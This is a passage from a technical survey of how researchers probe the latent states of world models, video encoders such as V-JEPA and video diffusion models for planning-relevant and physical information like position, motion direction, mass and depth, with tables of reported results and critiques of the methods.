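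The rank correlation explains only part of that range. It rises from 0.28 to 0.42 when action prediction is added, but DA-LeWM has nearly the same correlation and succeeds 29 points more often. Random plans also differ from the ones the planner chooses between at the end of its search. Among the 30 best plans at that stage, the rank correlation was close to zero for every variant. The experiment is good evidence that the probes missed something that matters for planning success, but weaker evidence about what they missed.

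The gap also shrinks with training. After ten epochs, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, compared with the published 96% for LeWorldModel. Wang and colleagues trained each variant once, so the reported uncertainty reflects variation across test episodes but not across training runs.

### How a readable state can rank plans badly

A probe learns its own weights, so it can magnify a quantity that barely affects the latent state and ignore everything else. The planner's cost gives all 192 entries equal weight. Suppose the agent's position affects 100 entries and the block's position only one, so that the squared latent distance to the goal is roughly 100a² + b², where a and b are how far the agent and the block still have to go. Two plans end as follows:

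| Plan | Agent's distance a | Block's distance b | True distance √(a² + b²) | Latent cost 100a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the block, end elsewhere | 5 | 1 | 5.1 | 2,501 |
| Leave the block, move to the agent's goal position | 0 | 6 | 6.0 | 36 |

A linear probe could recover both positions exactly, but the planner would still choose the plan that leaves the block where it is. SIGReg doesn't prevent this, because it pushes every direction of the latent space towards the same spread but doesn't control how many directions depend on each object.

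Wang and colleagues express this as a bound. If the encoder stretches true distances by a factor between μ and L, and the last predicted latent state is off by at most ε, then

μ·c_real − ε ≤ c_latent ≤ L·c_real + ε,

where c_real is the true distance to the goal and c_latent the latent distance. The planner is certain to rank two plans correctly only if μ times the worse plan's true distance exceeds L times the better plan's by more than 2ε. In the example, μ is 1, L is 10 and ε is 0, so the worse plan would have to end more than ten times as far away. Wang and colleagues didn't measure μ or L for their models.

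A real latent space can be distorted in this way. In the two-ball model from *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring*, for example, latent distances didn't reflect the ball that the agent had to steer. Singh's two TwoRoom encoders had almost equal probe scores, but one spread its latent states over about 19 effective dimensions and the other over about 68.

The error ε comes from the predictor, which probes on encoded states don't test. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider isolated this error by planning on CartPole with the true state as the latent state and adding noise to the transitions. The reward fell, but the probes' R² stayed at 1. When they then encoded the state nonlinearly, linear probes did poorly even without noise, but the reward still followed the accuracy of the predictions. Planning can therefore work well despite a low linear probe score, which fits DINO-WM's result in TwoRoom.

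Walls are another possible cause, because a straight line towards a goal in the next room may lead away from the door. Singh found that one encoder represented the wall to some extent, placing points in different rooms 1.79 times as far apart in its latent space as points in the same room at the same physical distance. In a test planned in advance, with start-to-goal distances matched, this model reached 79% of goals in the same room and 40% of those beyond the wall. But the gap fell from 39 points to 13 when Singh corrected the scale of the actions, and a better-trained model showed no significant gap.

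### Training on the change between latent states

If planning depends on how actions move the latent state, the change z_{t+1} − z_t may be more informative than z itself. Singh probed a model trained without an action-prediction loss and could read the sum of the intervening actions from this change alone with an R² of 0.90, so the action was already readable without that loss. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, adding the loss instead affected the size of the latent change. Its rank correlation with the size of the action was −0.03 for LeWorldModel, 0.38 with action prediction and 0.43 for DA-LeWM.

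Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, built a training method on this idea. It replaces SIGReg with a loss that trains a decoder to recover the actions from the change in latent state. This discourages collapse, because the decoder couldn't recover the actions if successive frames had the same latent state. PLDM's loss can include a similar term, but its decoder receives both latent states. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that z_{t+1} could then carry hints about the action without the transition itself being well represented. When they fixed the starting frames and varied only the action, Delta-JEPA's predictions separated clearly by action, while LeWorldModel's stayed close together, which would make it harder for a planner to choose the right action.

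| Success rate | TwoRoom | Reacher | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 93.7% | 64.3% | 76.1% | 57.3% |
| LeWorldModel | 74.9% | 79.9% | 84.5% | 64.1% |
| Delta-JEPA | 100.0% | 81.3% | 89.1% | 79.3% |

Delta-JEPA's advantage over LeWorldModel is large on TwoRoom and Cube. On PushT, it is smaller than the difference between published scores for LeWorldModel itself:

| LeWorldModel's success rate in | Training epochs | TwoRoom | PushT | Cube |
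|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 98.0% | 49.3% | 62.7% |
| Maes and colleagues | 10 | 87% | 96% | 74% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 | 74.9% | 84.5% | 64.1% |

On TwoRoom, the longer a study trained its model, the lower its success. The studies also differ in other ways, including the number of test episodes, so this may be a coincidence. Singh's probes reached an R² of 0.99 within the first epoch and never got worse, so a position probe could not have revealed such a decline.

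## V-JEPA: permanence, motion and physical properties in video encoders

LeWorldModel learned from recordings of a single task and encodes one frame at a time. V-JEPA (Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture), a video encoder from Meta, learned from about two million ordinary videos and encodes up to three seconds of video at once. Its latent states could therefore contain information about how an object moves, whether it still exists when hidden behind a screen, and perhaps how heavy or slippery it is.

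Researchers have looked for this information in two ways. A surprise test measures how far the model's prediction is from what happens next in a video, and it needs no labels or probe. Other studies train probes on the frozen encoder. The same model can fail the surprise test and do well when probed.

### How V-JEPA learns

V-JEPA divides a clip of 16 frames into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames each. At 224 by 224 pixels, this gives 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 tokens. One training step works as follows:

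1. Hide several large areas of the picture for the whole length of the clip, so that a neighbouring frame doesn't give the answer away.
2. Run the encoder f on the tokens that remain visible.
3. Run a second encoder, f̄, on the complete clip. Its vectors at the hidden positions are the targets.
4. Give the output of f and the hidden positions δ to a smaller network, the predictor g, which predicts the target vectors.
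5. Adjust f and g to reduce the loss, then move the weights of f̄ slightly towards those of f.

The loss adds up absolute differences, with sg as the stop-gradient operator from Dreamer's losses:

L = ‖g(f(x_visible), δ) − sg[f̄(x)]_hidden‖₁

Early in training, each step moves the weights of f̄ only 0.2% of the way towards those of f. This slowly updated copy protects the model from collapse.

Because V-JEPA's targets are features, the model doesn't have to reproduce details that can't be inferred from the visible patches. *OmniRAS* (2026), which continues V-JEPA's training on surgical video, gives reflections and smoke as examples. It also points out that the targets change during training, so the loss can fall without the features improving, and researchers need probes to measure progress. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removed this problem by first training the target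 encoder to reconstruct pixels and then freezing it. The loss of a second encoder, trained to predict the frozen encoder's features, closely tracked that second encoder's accuracy on later tasks (R² = 0.951).

V-JEPA 2 keeps the original method and trains on a much larger collection of videos. V-JEPA 2.1, from 2026, changes the loss. The earlier versions compute it only at hidden positions, so nothing directly trains the vector of a visible patch to describe that patch. *Human-JEPA* (2026) writes the new loss with a second term of the same form for the visible positions, weighted by λ:

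L = ‖ẑ_hidden − sg[f̄(x)]_hidden‖₁ + λ‖ẑ_visible − sg[f̄(x)]_visible‖₁,

where ẑ is the predictor's output. The targets for the second term come from several layers of the encoder.

### Surprise on impossible videos

Developmental psychologists study what infants expect of objects by showing them an impossible event and measuring how long they look. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to V-JEPA. Each test uses two videos that differ in a single event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos, but in one it never comes out.

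The encoder processes C frames starting at time t, and the predictor predicts the features of the next M frames. Surprise is the distance between this prediction and the features that the target encoder computes from the real frames:

Sₜ = ‖g(f(V from t to t + C)) − f̄(V from t to t + C + M)_future‖₁

Garrido and colleagues averaged Sₜ over each video and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video had the higher average. Random guessing would score 50%.

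Surprise is only slightly higher for impossible videos than for possible ones. In the object permanence tests on IntPhys, a benchmark of simulated scenes, it averaged about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, with a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016 within each group. The surprise of a single video therefore depends mostly on how complicated its scene is. The test works because both videos in a pair show the same scene, which cancels this effect.

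The largest model scored 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, both simulated benchmarks, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. VideoMAEv2, which learns by predicting the pixels of hidden patches, scored only slightly above untrained networks, as did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both language models are now several generations old.

For the scores on individual properties, Garrido and colleagues trained a medium-sized V-JEPA five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks:

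| Property | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Continuity (no jumps in space or time) | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Shape constancy | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Support (objects need something under them) | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
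| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Colour constancy, solidity, collision | GRASP | no significant gain | – |
| Object permanence | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Gravity, solidity | InfLevel | no significant gain | – |

These are best-case figures because Garrido and colleagues chose the context length C separately for each property and benchmark to maximise the score, for the untrained networks as well as for V-JEPA. With one fixed length, V-JEPA's scores fell somewhat but stayed above chance. The 85.7% score has a standard deviation of 7.6 points across the five training runs.

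The two gravity results probably differ because InfLevel also tests memory. Its gravity and solidity videos first show a container, such as a cup that may have no bottom, and only later show an object being dropped into it. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds at a time, so the earlier view of the cup's bottom is no longer in its input when the object falls. Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if every container were ordinary. V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of the untrained networks, which suggests the relabelled task has shortcuts.

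Memory doesn't explain the weak results on collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the results are weak because collisions are rare in the training videos and the frame rate is too low. At 5.33 frames per second, consecutive frames are 0.19 seconds apart, far longer than two hard objects stay in contact.

The permanence score also combines events in plain sight with events behind a screen. On IntPhys's private test set, the largest model and human volunteers judged single videos without a partner for comparison. The error below is one minus the AUC, so guessing gives 50%:

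| Property | V-JEPA, visible | V-JEPA, hidden | People, visible | People, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 8.0% | 28.1% | 18.0% | 30.0% |
| Shape constancy | 11.9% | 29.7% | 22.0% | 30.0% |
| Continuity | 7.8% | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.0% |

Strictly, object permanence concerns only the hidden events, on which V-JEPA does about as well as people but far from perfectly. A medium-sized V-JEPA had a 47.8% error rate on hidden permanence events, which is close to chance.

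Garrido and colleagues also varied the training videos and the masking. Models trained on 128 hours of instructional videos still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property, but models trained only on short clips of hand movements barely beat chance. Hiding random patches instead of large areas lowered scores by about 5 points on IntPhys, compared with about 20 on ordinary video classification.

### The jump a third of the way through the network

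VideoMAEv2's poor surprise scores could mean that its encoder lacks the relevant information, or only that its pixel errors don't reveal it. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of VideoMAEv2 and of three sizes of V-JEPA 2. Their main probe was a linear one, trained on the average of all tokens to distinguish possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones.

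In V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers, jumped to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle third and fell towards the output. The jump occurred at the same relative depth in all three model sizes. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, so its encoder holds information that was not apparent from its prediction errors. The smaller VideoMAEv2 models showed no reliable jump.

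Joseph and colleagues call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. Probes for counting objects, classifying images and recognising actions showed no such jump, but a probe for whether a video's frames were in order did. So the jump seems to mark where the network combines information across time, and it may not be specific to physics.

The decline towards the output matters because most studies probe the last layer. When Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on each layer of the medium-sized V-JEPA 2 and repeated the surprise test, the middle layers again did best.

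### Speed, direction and acceleration

To separate the components of motion, Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 videos of a ball rolling across an empty floor, one for each combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points. Because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction, the probe predicts sin θ and cos θ instead of the angle θ.

Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but they could read direction reliably only from the jump onward, at about layer 8 in the 24-layer model. Before the jump, each patch held only part of the information about direction, tied to its position on the screen. Probes on single patches improved sharply between layers 7 and 8, and from layer 8 on, a probe trained on one half of the picture also worked on the other half. The same depth pattern appeared for objects in CLEVRER's collision videos, but with much lower scores.

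A further 280 videos showed a ball accelerating from rest. Acceleration was also readable early, and Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't derive it from velocity, but their videos can't establish this. A ball that starts at rest with constant acceleration a has speed a × t after t seconds, so in clips of equal length its average speed is proportional to its acceleration. A probe could therefore score perfectly on acceleration by reading speed. Separating the two would require balls that start at different speeds.

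### Do the physics judgement and direction share a code?

A physics engine computes an object's direction once and uses it for every later calculation. If V-JEPA 2 worked this way, the information behind its judgement of possible and impossible videos might overlap with its information about direction. Joseph and colleagues tested this by finding the set of directions in the latent space that carries each quantity:

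1. Train a linear probe for the quantity.
2. Remove from the latent states everything along the probe's weight vectors: X ← X − XQQᵀ, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the weights.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probes do little better than chance.

The collected weight vectors span a subspace. With Q_A and Q_B as the matrices for two subspaces, the share of B that lies inside A is

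overlap = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / dim(B),

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. Two random subspaces overlap by dim(A)/d on average, where d is the number of entries in the latent state, here 1,024.

At layer 8, the physics subspace, which separates possible from impossible videos, had 15 dimensions, while the direction subspace had 136 and the speed subspace had 28. The physics subspace's overlap with the direction subspace was 12.9%, compared with 13.3% (136/1,024) expected by chance. Its overlap with the speed subspace was 3.0%, compared with 2.7% by chance. The average angle between the physics and direction subspaces was 69°, and between the physics and speed subspaces it was 81°. The physics subspace is therefore nearly perpendicular to the other two, as random subspaces of these sizes would be.

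Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't reuse direction of motion for the physics judgement, but the evidence for this is limited in two ways. Probe weights depend on correlations in the training data, through the term SᵀS in the ridge formula, so a probe fitted on rolling balls and one fitted on IntPhys scenes could have different weights even if they relied on a shared feature. Storing the two separately also doesn't rule out reuse, since a physics engine would store its result separately from the direction it used to compute it.

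An experiment on the network's attention gives better evidence that the two are separate. Attention is the step in which each token collects information from others. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby tokens in the layers around the jump and repeated the probes:

| Blocked attention | Direction, R² | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
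| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Blocking attention within three time steps reduced the physics judgement to chance but left direction mostly readable. Blocking it within three patches and one time step made direction nearly unreadable but left some of the physics judgement intact. Joseph and colleagues conclude from the table that both rely on local attention. This is partly true, but the two evidently depend on different parts of it. The three-time-step block is also only loosely "local", because a clip has just eight time steps and the block removes 44 of the 64 possible pairings between them.

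### What it took to steer direction

Many individual units respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and together their preferred directions cover the full circle. Changing the latent state within this circular pattern barely affected the direction that a probe read out, because direction was also encoded in many other dimensions. In one analysis, the repeated-probe procedure took roughly 40 to 50 dimensions to exhaust the information about direction, and the overlap calculation found 136 dimensions at layer 8.

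Joseph and colleagues therefore edited many dimensions at once. They solved for new values for the part of a latent state inside the direction subspace, so that all the probes would output the target angle, and left the rest of the state unchanged. The test videos covered all eight directions, and the target was always 90°. To check the result, they trained a separate probe on videos that were not used to build the edit.

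| Edit | Average distance from the target, according to the separate probe |
|---|---|
| None | 82.9° |
| Using 1 to 5 successive probes | more than 50° |
| Using 20 successive probes | 11.9° |

This shows that the direction code is redundant, and that an edit based on one set of videos also works on a probe trained on another. It doesn't show that the edit would make V-JEPA 2 predict a ball rolling the other way. In Rayworld, edits that changed the probe's output as intended hardly moved the predicted disc. Because V-JEPA 2 has a predictor, this can be tested directly by editing the encoded state, running the predictor, and comparing its output with the features of a real video in which the ball rolls at 90°.

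### Linear, MLP and attentive probes on two benchmarks

Punzo and colleagues compared the three kinds of probe across model families on two benchmarks. The first, IntPhys2, tests permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects don't change their properties). A scene counts as correct only if the probe rates both possible clips above both impossible ones, which happens one time in six with random scores. The second is the video-pair test described earlier, adapted from Minimal Video Pairs (MVP). Independent guesses get both videos of a pair right one time in four.

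The table gives the best layer's score for the largest version of each model, averaged over three runs:

| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, MLP | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, MLP | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 45.8% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 87.7% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 54.2% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 86.3% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6% | 39.9% | 58.8% | 43.2% | 71.9% | 92.5% |
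| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 35.3% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 64.7% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0% | 47.7% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 66.4% | 89.9% |

On MVP, the choice of probe matters more than the choice of model. The linear and MLP probes average the tokens, which obscures when and where something happened. The five encoders' scores differ by at most about five points with attentive probes, but by up to 23 points with MLP probes. Punzo and colleagues also tested a video generator, LTX-Video, whose attentive-probe scores were lower than the encoders' on both benchmarks.

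The IntPhys2 test set is too small to rank the models. It has 51 scenes, so each one changes accuracy by about two points, and V-JEPA 2's score of 66.0% has a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs. VideoMAE has the highest attentive score even though it learns by reconstructing pixels, which is another sign that an encoder can contain information that a surprise test does not detect.

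Newer and larger models didn't score consistently higher. V-JEPA 2.1 scored below V-JEPA 2 in every column, with a 14-point gap for the MLP probe on MVP. Its extra training loss at visible positions may make each token describe its own patch more closely, so that averaging the tokens discards more information, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Punzo and colleagues checked whether the probes relied on motion by shuffling the frames of the test clips or replacing every frame with a copy of a single one. V-JEPA's attentive score on MVP dropped by 23 points with shuffled frames and by 84 with a single frame. On IntPhys2, shuffling lowered V-JEPA 2's score by about 24 points but left V-JEPA 2.1's linear and attentive scores unchanged. V-JEPA 2.1 seems to have solved those scenes from the content of the frames, regardless of their order.

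More than half of the MVP pairs come from InfLevel, where V-JEPA scored only 62% on the surprise test. Some of the gap between this and the probe's 95% may reflect information that the surprise test misses. But the probe trained on 2,965 pairs from the same few filmed and simulated set-ups, so it could have learned their regularities even with each pair kept on one side of the split.

The study probed only four depths, so it can't confirm a jump one third of the way through the network. V-JEPA 2 was at chance on IntPhys2 at one quarter depth and best at three quarters, which is consistent with a jump in between. On MVP, its MLP score was highest at the last layer, so the decline towards the output that Joseph and colleagues saw isn't universal.

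### Mass and friction, and why clean scenes can't rank encoders

A single image doesn't show an object's mass or friction, so *CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) tests in simulation whether an encoder can infer them from events. The encoder receives two full clips of a puck striking a box at known speeds, and a third clip that stops at the moment of contact. A ridge regression on the encoder's frozen features then predicts how far the box will slide.

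Basic mechanics shows what the regression needs. If a puck of mass M hits a box of mass m at speed u, and e measures how bouncy the collision is, the box starts at speed v = (1 + e)Mu/(M + m). Friction μ stops it after a distance

d = v²/(2μg) = k·u², where k = [(1 + e)M/(M + m)]²/(2μg).

Suppose the box slides 6 cm after a strike at 0.45 m/s. At 0.60 m/s it will slide 6 × (0.60/0.45)² = 10.7 cm. This calculation depends on mass m and friction μ only through k, and a heavy, slippery box can have the same k as a light, rough one. Measured slides are therefore enough to predict a new one. In the simulator, the true distances of the first two slides predicted the third with an R² of 0.992.

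As a control, Mehta and Baviskar swapped the two full clips for those of another box. The gain of about 0.50 in R² from the clips then disappeared, so the regression was using the box's own history. They ran the test in a clean scene, with a fixed camera and an empty table, and in a varied scene, where the camera, lighting, floor and two extra objects changed with every clip. The physics was the same in both.

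| Input to the regression | Clean scene, R² | Varied scene, R² | Miss when choosing a push, varied scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 4.0 mm |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 | 7.1 mm |
| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 | 13.5 mm |
| Untrained transformer | 0.977 | 0.476 | 19.6 mm |
| Differences between frames | 0.996 | 0.944 | 5.7 mm |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 8.5 mm |
| Speed of the push only | 0.524 | 0.514 | 19.0 mm |

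In the clean scene, raw pixels match V-JEPA 2 and an untrained network comes within 0.02 of it. This is because the camera is fixed, so the box's displacement is a fixed pattern of pixel positions, which almost any encoding preserves. In the varied scene, the untrained network does no better than a prediction that ignores the box, while V-JEPA 2 keeps nearly all of its accuracy. The last column shows results on a task where the regression picks a push speed to move the box a given distance and the simulator carries out the push.

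The varied scene still isn't very hard. Simple differences between frames beat VideoMAE, and Mehta and Baviskar suspect that the camera moves too little to disturb those differences. The varied scene also uses a wider field of view, which makes the objects look smaller, so it isn't clear which change lowered the scores. The test covers only boxes and single collisions in a simulator.

Probes for mass and friction were even less informative in the clean scene. V-JEPA 2 scored an R² of 0.965 for mass and 0.904 for friction, but raw pixels scored higher, at 0.983 and 0.940. The untrained transformer's friction score rose from 0.361 to 0.672 when Mehta and Baviskar joined the frame vectors end to end instead of averaging them. DINOv2 reached only 0.451 with joined vectors, and joining them did not improve the untrained transformer's predictions of the slide.

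They also removed the probed mass information from the features, much as Joseph and colleagues removed direction, and fitted the regression again. For raw pixels, this lowered R² by 0.001 in the clean scene and by 0.350 in the varied one. Raw pixels record the box's position in every frame, so in the clean scene other information could replace what was removed. For V-JEPA 2, R² fell by 0.219 in the clean scene and 0.333 in the varied one. Whether a prediction depends on a property that a probe can read can therefore change with the scene, even when the encoder stays the same.

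Mehta and Baviskar recommend that benchmarks report scores for random features and raw pixels alongside the best model's, and that anyone who changes a property first check in the simulator that the change affects the outcome. In their earlier benchmark, changing the property had no measurable effect in 13 of 20 combinations of task and property. Two of the tasks, for instance, involved dropping an object, and mass doesn't change how an object falls.

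Their result is also relevant to the rolling-ball videos of Joseph and colleagues, which have a fixed overhead camera and an empty floor. Speed may be readable from V-JEPA 2's first layers simply because the ball's displacement is visible in the pixels. Probing an untrained copy would show how much of the early speed signal comes from training.

### Elasticity and viscosity

*Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* (2025) extends the search to three properties that only show over time: the elasticity of a bouncing object, the viscosity of a flowing liquid, and the friction of an object sliding on a surface. For example, a ball dropped from 1 m that rebounds to 0.64 m keeps √0.64 = 80% of its speed at each bounce, which cannot be determined from a single frame. For each property, the paper provides simulated videos for training and testing, and a set of real videos.

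The readout, which resembles an attentive probe, did about as well on V-JEPA 2 as on DynamiCrafter, a video generation model. Both readouts did worse than a reference method that receives the relevant visual cues directly from classical computer vision, so the clips contain more information about these properties than either readout recovered. Video language models did worse than both readouts, though better prompts helped.

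## Video diffusion models: depth, geometry and motion in intermediate features

V-JEPA encodes a finished video in one pass, so a researcher who probes it mainly has to choose a layer. A video diffusion model turns random noise into a video over dozens of steps, and each layer has a different latent state at each step, so the researcher also has to choose a step. In an early probing result from 2023, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes could read scene geometry, such as depth, from an image diffusion model, according to *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026).

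Image generators learn from flat pictures without depth labels. Video contains more evidence about depth, because nearby objects shift further across the picture than distant ones when the camera moves sideways. Studies of two different video generators have still reached opposite conclusions about whether they encode depth at least as clearly as image generators do.

### Noise levels, layers and steps

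Many video diffusion models work on compressed video, while the Atari model DIAMOND works directly on pixels. The autoencoder of Wan 2.1, a video generator, turns 97 frames of 256 by 256 pixels into 25 time slices of 32 by 32 positions, with 16 numbers at each position. The compressed video has about 47 times fewer numbers than the original.

Write x for the compressed video, ε for random noise of the same shape, and t for the noise level, which runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (no noise). Two studies of video generators, Hong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionBrowser*, and Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry Forcing*, describe a common method called flow matching:

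- noisy video: xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε
- training loss: ‖v(xₜ, t) − (ε − x)‖²

The network v learns to predict the difference between the noise and the clean video. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly moves xₜ a small distance against the predicted direction until t reaches 0. Because xₜ = x + t(ε − x), each prediction also gives an estimate of the finished video:

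x̂ = xₜ − t · v(xₜ, t)

For a single entry with x = 2, ε = −1 and t = 0.8, xₜ is −0.4 and the correct prediction is −3. If the network predicts −2.5, its estimate of the clean value is −0.4 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 1.6. A step down to t = 0.78 moves xₜ only from −0.4 to −0.35. The estimate can therefore be close to the final value while the video is still mostly noise.

A researcher can obtain latent states in two ways. The first is to add noise to an existing video, at a chosen noise level, and run the network once. If the video comes from a simulator, its true depths and speeds are available as labels. The second is to record the latent states at a chosen denoising step while the network generates a new video. The video doesn't exist until the last step, so the labels usually come from running another model on the finished video.

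The noise level matters because at t = 1 xₜ contains no information about the video, while near t = 0 a probe may read what is already visible in the input. Models can also have very different noise levels at the same fraction of the denoising steps. Ghorbani compared two generators of human motion a fifth of the way through denoising and found a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.10 in one and 0.002 in the other.

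Hong and colleagues probed a version of Wan 2.1 that has 30 layers, called blocks, and ran it for 50 steps. That gives 1,500 combinations of block and step to probe, so choosing the best one on the test videos would inflate the score.

### Depth in a frozen video generator

Three claims about geometry are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read depth from a frozen generator | Train only the probe | Hong and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
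| A generator can predict depth after further training | Train the generator on geometry, then read out depth | Wu and colleagues |
| Generated videos are geometrically consistent | Check the finished videos across viewpoints | Wu and colleagues |

Any of these can hold without the others. For example, a probe might decode a plausible depth map from every frame of a video even if a sofa in it changes shape as the camera turns.

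Hong and colleagues generated 1,000 videos with Wan 2.1, using 25 prompts from each of 40 categories. They then used another model, DiffusionRenderer, to estimate the depth, surface orientation and base colour (colour without lighting) of each finished video. At each block and step, they trained a single linear layer to predict these maps from the frozen latent states.

They scored the predictions by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 log₁₀(R²/MSE), where R is the range of possible values and MSE is the mean squared error. Higher is better, and an increase of 3 points means the mean squared error is roughly halved.

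| Denoising completed | Depth, linear probe | Colour image, linear probe | Colour image, decoded from x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 14.52 | 14.74 | 12.07 |
| 10% | 15.52 | 17.96 | 16.98 |
| 16% | 15.69 | 19.18 | 19.59 |
| 20% | 15.69 | 19.60 | 20.69 |

The depth score stopped improving after about 16% of the steps, while the colour score kept rising. Depth was easiest to read from the middle blocks and became harder to read in the last one, much as the physics judgement did in V-JEPA 2. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model determines a scene's layout and geometry early and refines its appearance later.

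The quality of the depth readings is harder to judge. Their mean absolute error at 10% of the steps was 0.140. If depths were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.25 and a PSNR of 10.8. Real depth maps aren't spread evenly, and the comparison includes neither a constant guess nor an untrained network. The PSNR was already 14.52 after 4% of the steps, when the video is still almost entirely noise. Part of that score may reflect what most scenes have in common, such as near ground at the bottom of the frame and distant sky at the top, or what the prompt implies.

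The labels are also predictions from another model, DiffusionRenderer, so the score measures agreement with that model. Hong and colleagues show an example in which the label has the wrong geometry and their own decoder gives a more plausible shape. Such label errors would lower a good probe's score.

### Why early readings are blurred

Early in denoising, many different videos are still possible. A network trained on squared error predicts their average, so a hand that might move up or down becomes a blur across both paths. Hong and colleagues call this the superposition problem.

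One demonstration used four-frame videos of a white dot that moves left, moves right or stays still. A finished video contains four bright dots, one per frame. After a small diffusion model had completed 200 of its 1,000 steps, its estimate of the finished video contained 5.0 bright dots on average, with several in some frames. When the starting position also varied, the estimate contained 0.7 bright dots, compared with 3.8 in real videos, because averaging over possible videos made the dots too faint.

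A linear probe trained on squared error averages in the same way. Its depth map at an early step is best understood as a mean of the depth maps of the scenes that could still emerge, and it may match none of them. Hong and colleagues therefore trained four nonlinear decoders together, with a loss that pushes each towards one possible outcome, and averaged their outputs. This raised the depth score at 10% of the steps from 15.52 to 16.95.

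They also used these decoders to edit a video during generation. They changed the latent state at 10% of the steps until the decoded colour, depth or surface orientation moved towards a chosen target, then let denoising continue. Some edits carried through to the finished video, and changing the colour of a scene didn't change its lighting or texture. However, a sphere added at the 20th block gradually dissolved in later steps, and removing half of the depth map didn't work. These are selected examples without a success rate, so they suggest that the model uses some of the information the decoders read but don't show how reliably.

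### A depth head that failed, and a model trained on geometry

Wu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the Diffusion Forcing Transformer (DFoT), which generates videos of houses from a starting image and a list of camera positions. They froze the model and trained a DPT head, a multi-layer decoder often used for depth, to predict depth maps from the model's latent states. The labels came from VGGT, a model that infers 3D structure from images. The scenes reconstructed from these predictions had no meaningful geometry.

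The DPT head may have failed on DFoT because it trained from scratch for only 2,500 steps of four clips each, and a large decoder may need more. With enough training, its failure would be stronger evidence against depth in DFoT, since a DPT head can compute far more than a linear probe. The two studies also used different generators. Wan 2.1 learned from large and varied video collections, whereas DFoT has a seven-layer backbone. They judged success differently too, one by a numerical score and the other by the look of a reconstructed scene. A linear probe on DFoT, scored as Hong and colleagues scored theirs, would make the results comparable.

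Wu and colleagues then trained DFoT further so that its latent states would match VGGT's. Write h for DFoT's latent state at one patch and y for VGGT's. A small network f maps h to the same size as y, and a second network g adjusts the result. The method adds two losses to the usual one:

- angular alignment: −cos(y, f(h))
- scale alignment: ‖g(f(h)/‖f(h)‖) − y‖²

The cosine measures only direction. It is 1 for the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8), although the second is twice as long, so the scale loss has to recover the lengths. Using a plain squared error between the two sets of features made the generated videos far worse. Their Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which measures how far a set of generated videos is from real ones, was 1,648 compared with 243.

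After this training, VGGT's depth head could reconstruct a scene from the aligned latent states. This supports the claim that a generator can learn to provide depth, but it gives little evidence about what DFoT had learned from video alone, because the alignment loss supplies the geometry directly. The before-and-after comparison is also uneven, since the aligned model used VGGT's fully trained depth head and the original model used a new one.

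### Whether the generated videos are consistent

Wu and colleagues tested the generated videos with two error measures, where lower is better. For the reprojection error, the mapping program DROID-SLAM reconstructs the 3D scene from a video, projects its points back into each frame, and measures how far they land from where they appear. For the revisit error, the virtual camera turns a full circle over 256 frames, and the researchers compare the last frame with the first.

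| Model, 256-frame videos | FVD | Reprojection error | Revisit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFoT | 364 | 0.3575 | 297 |
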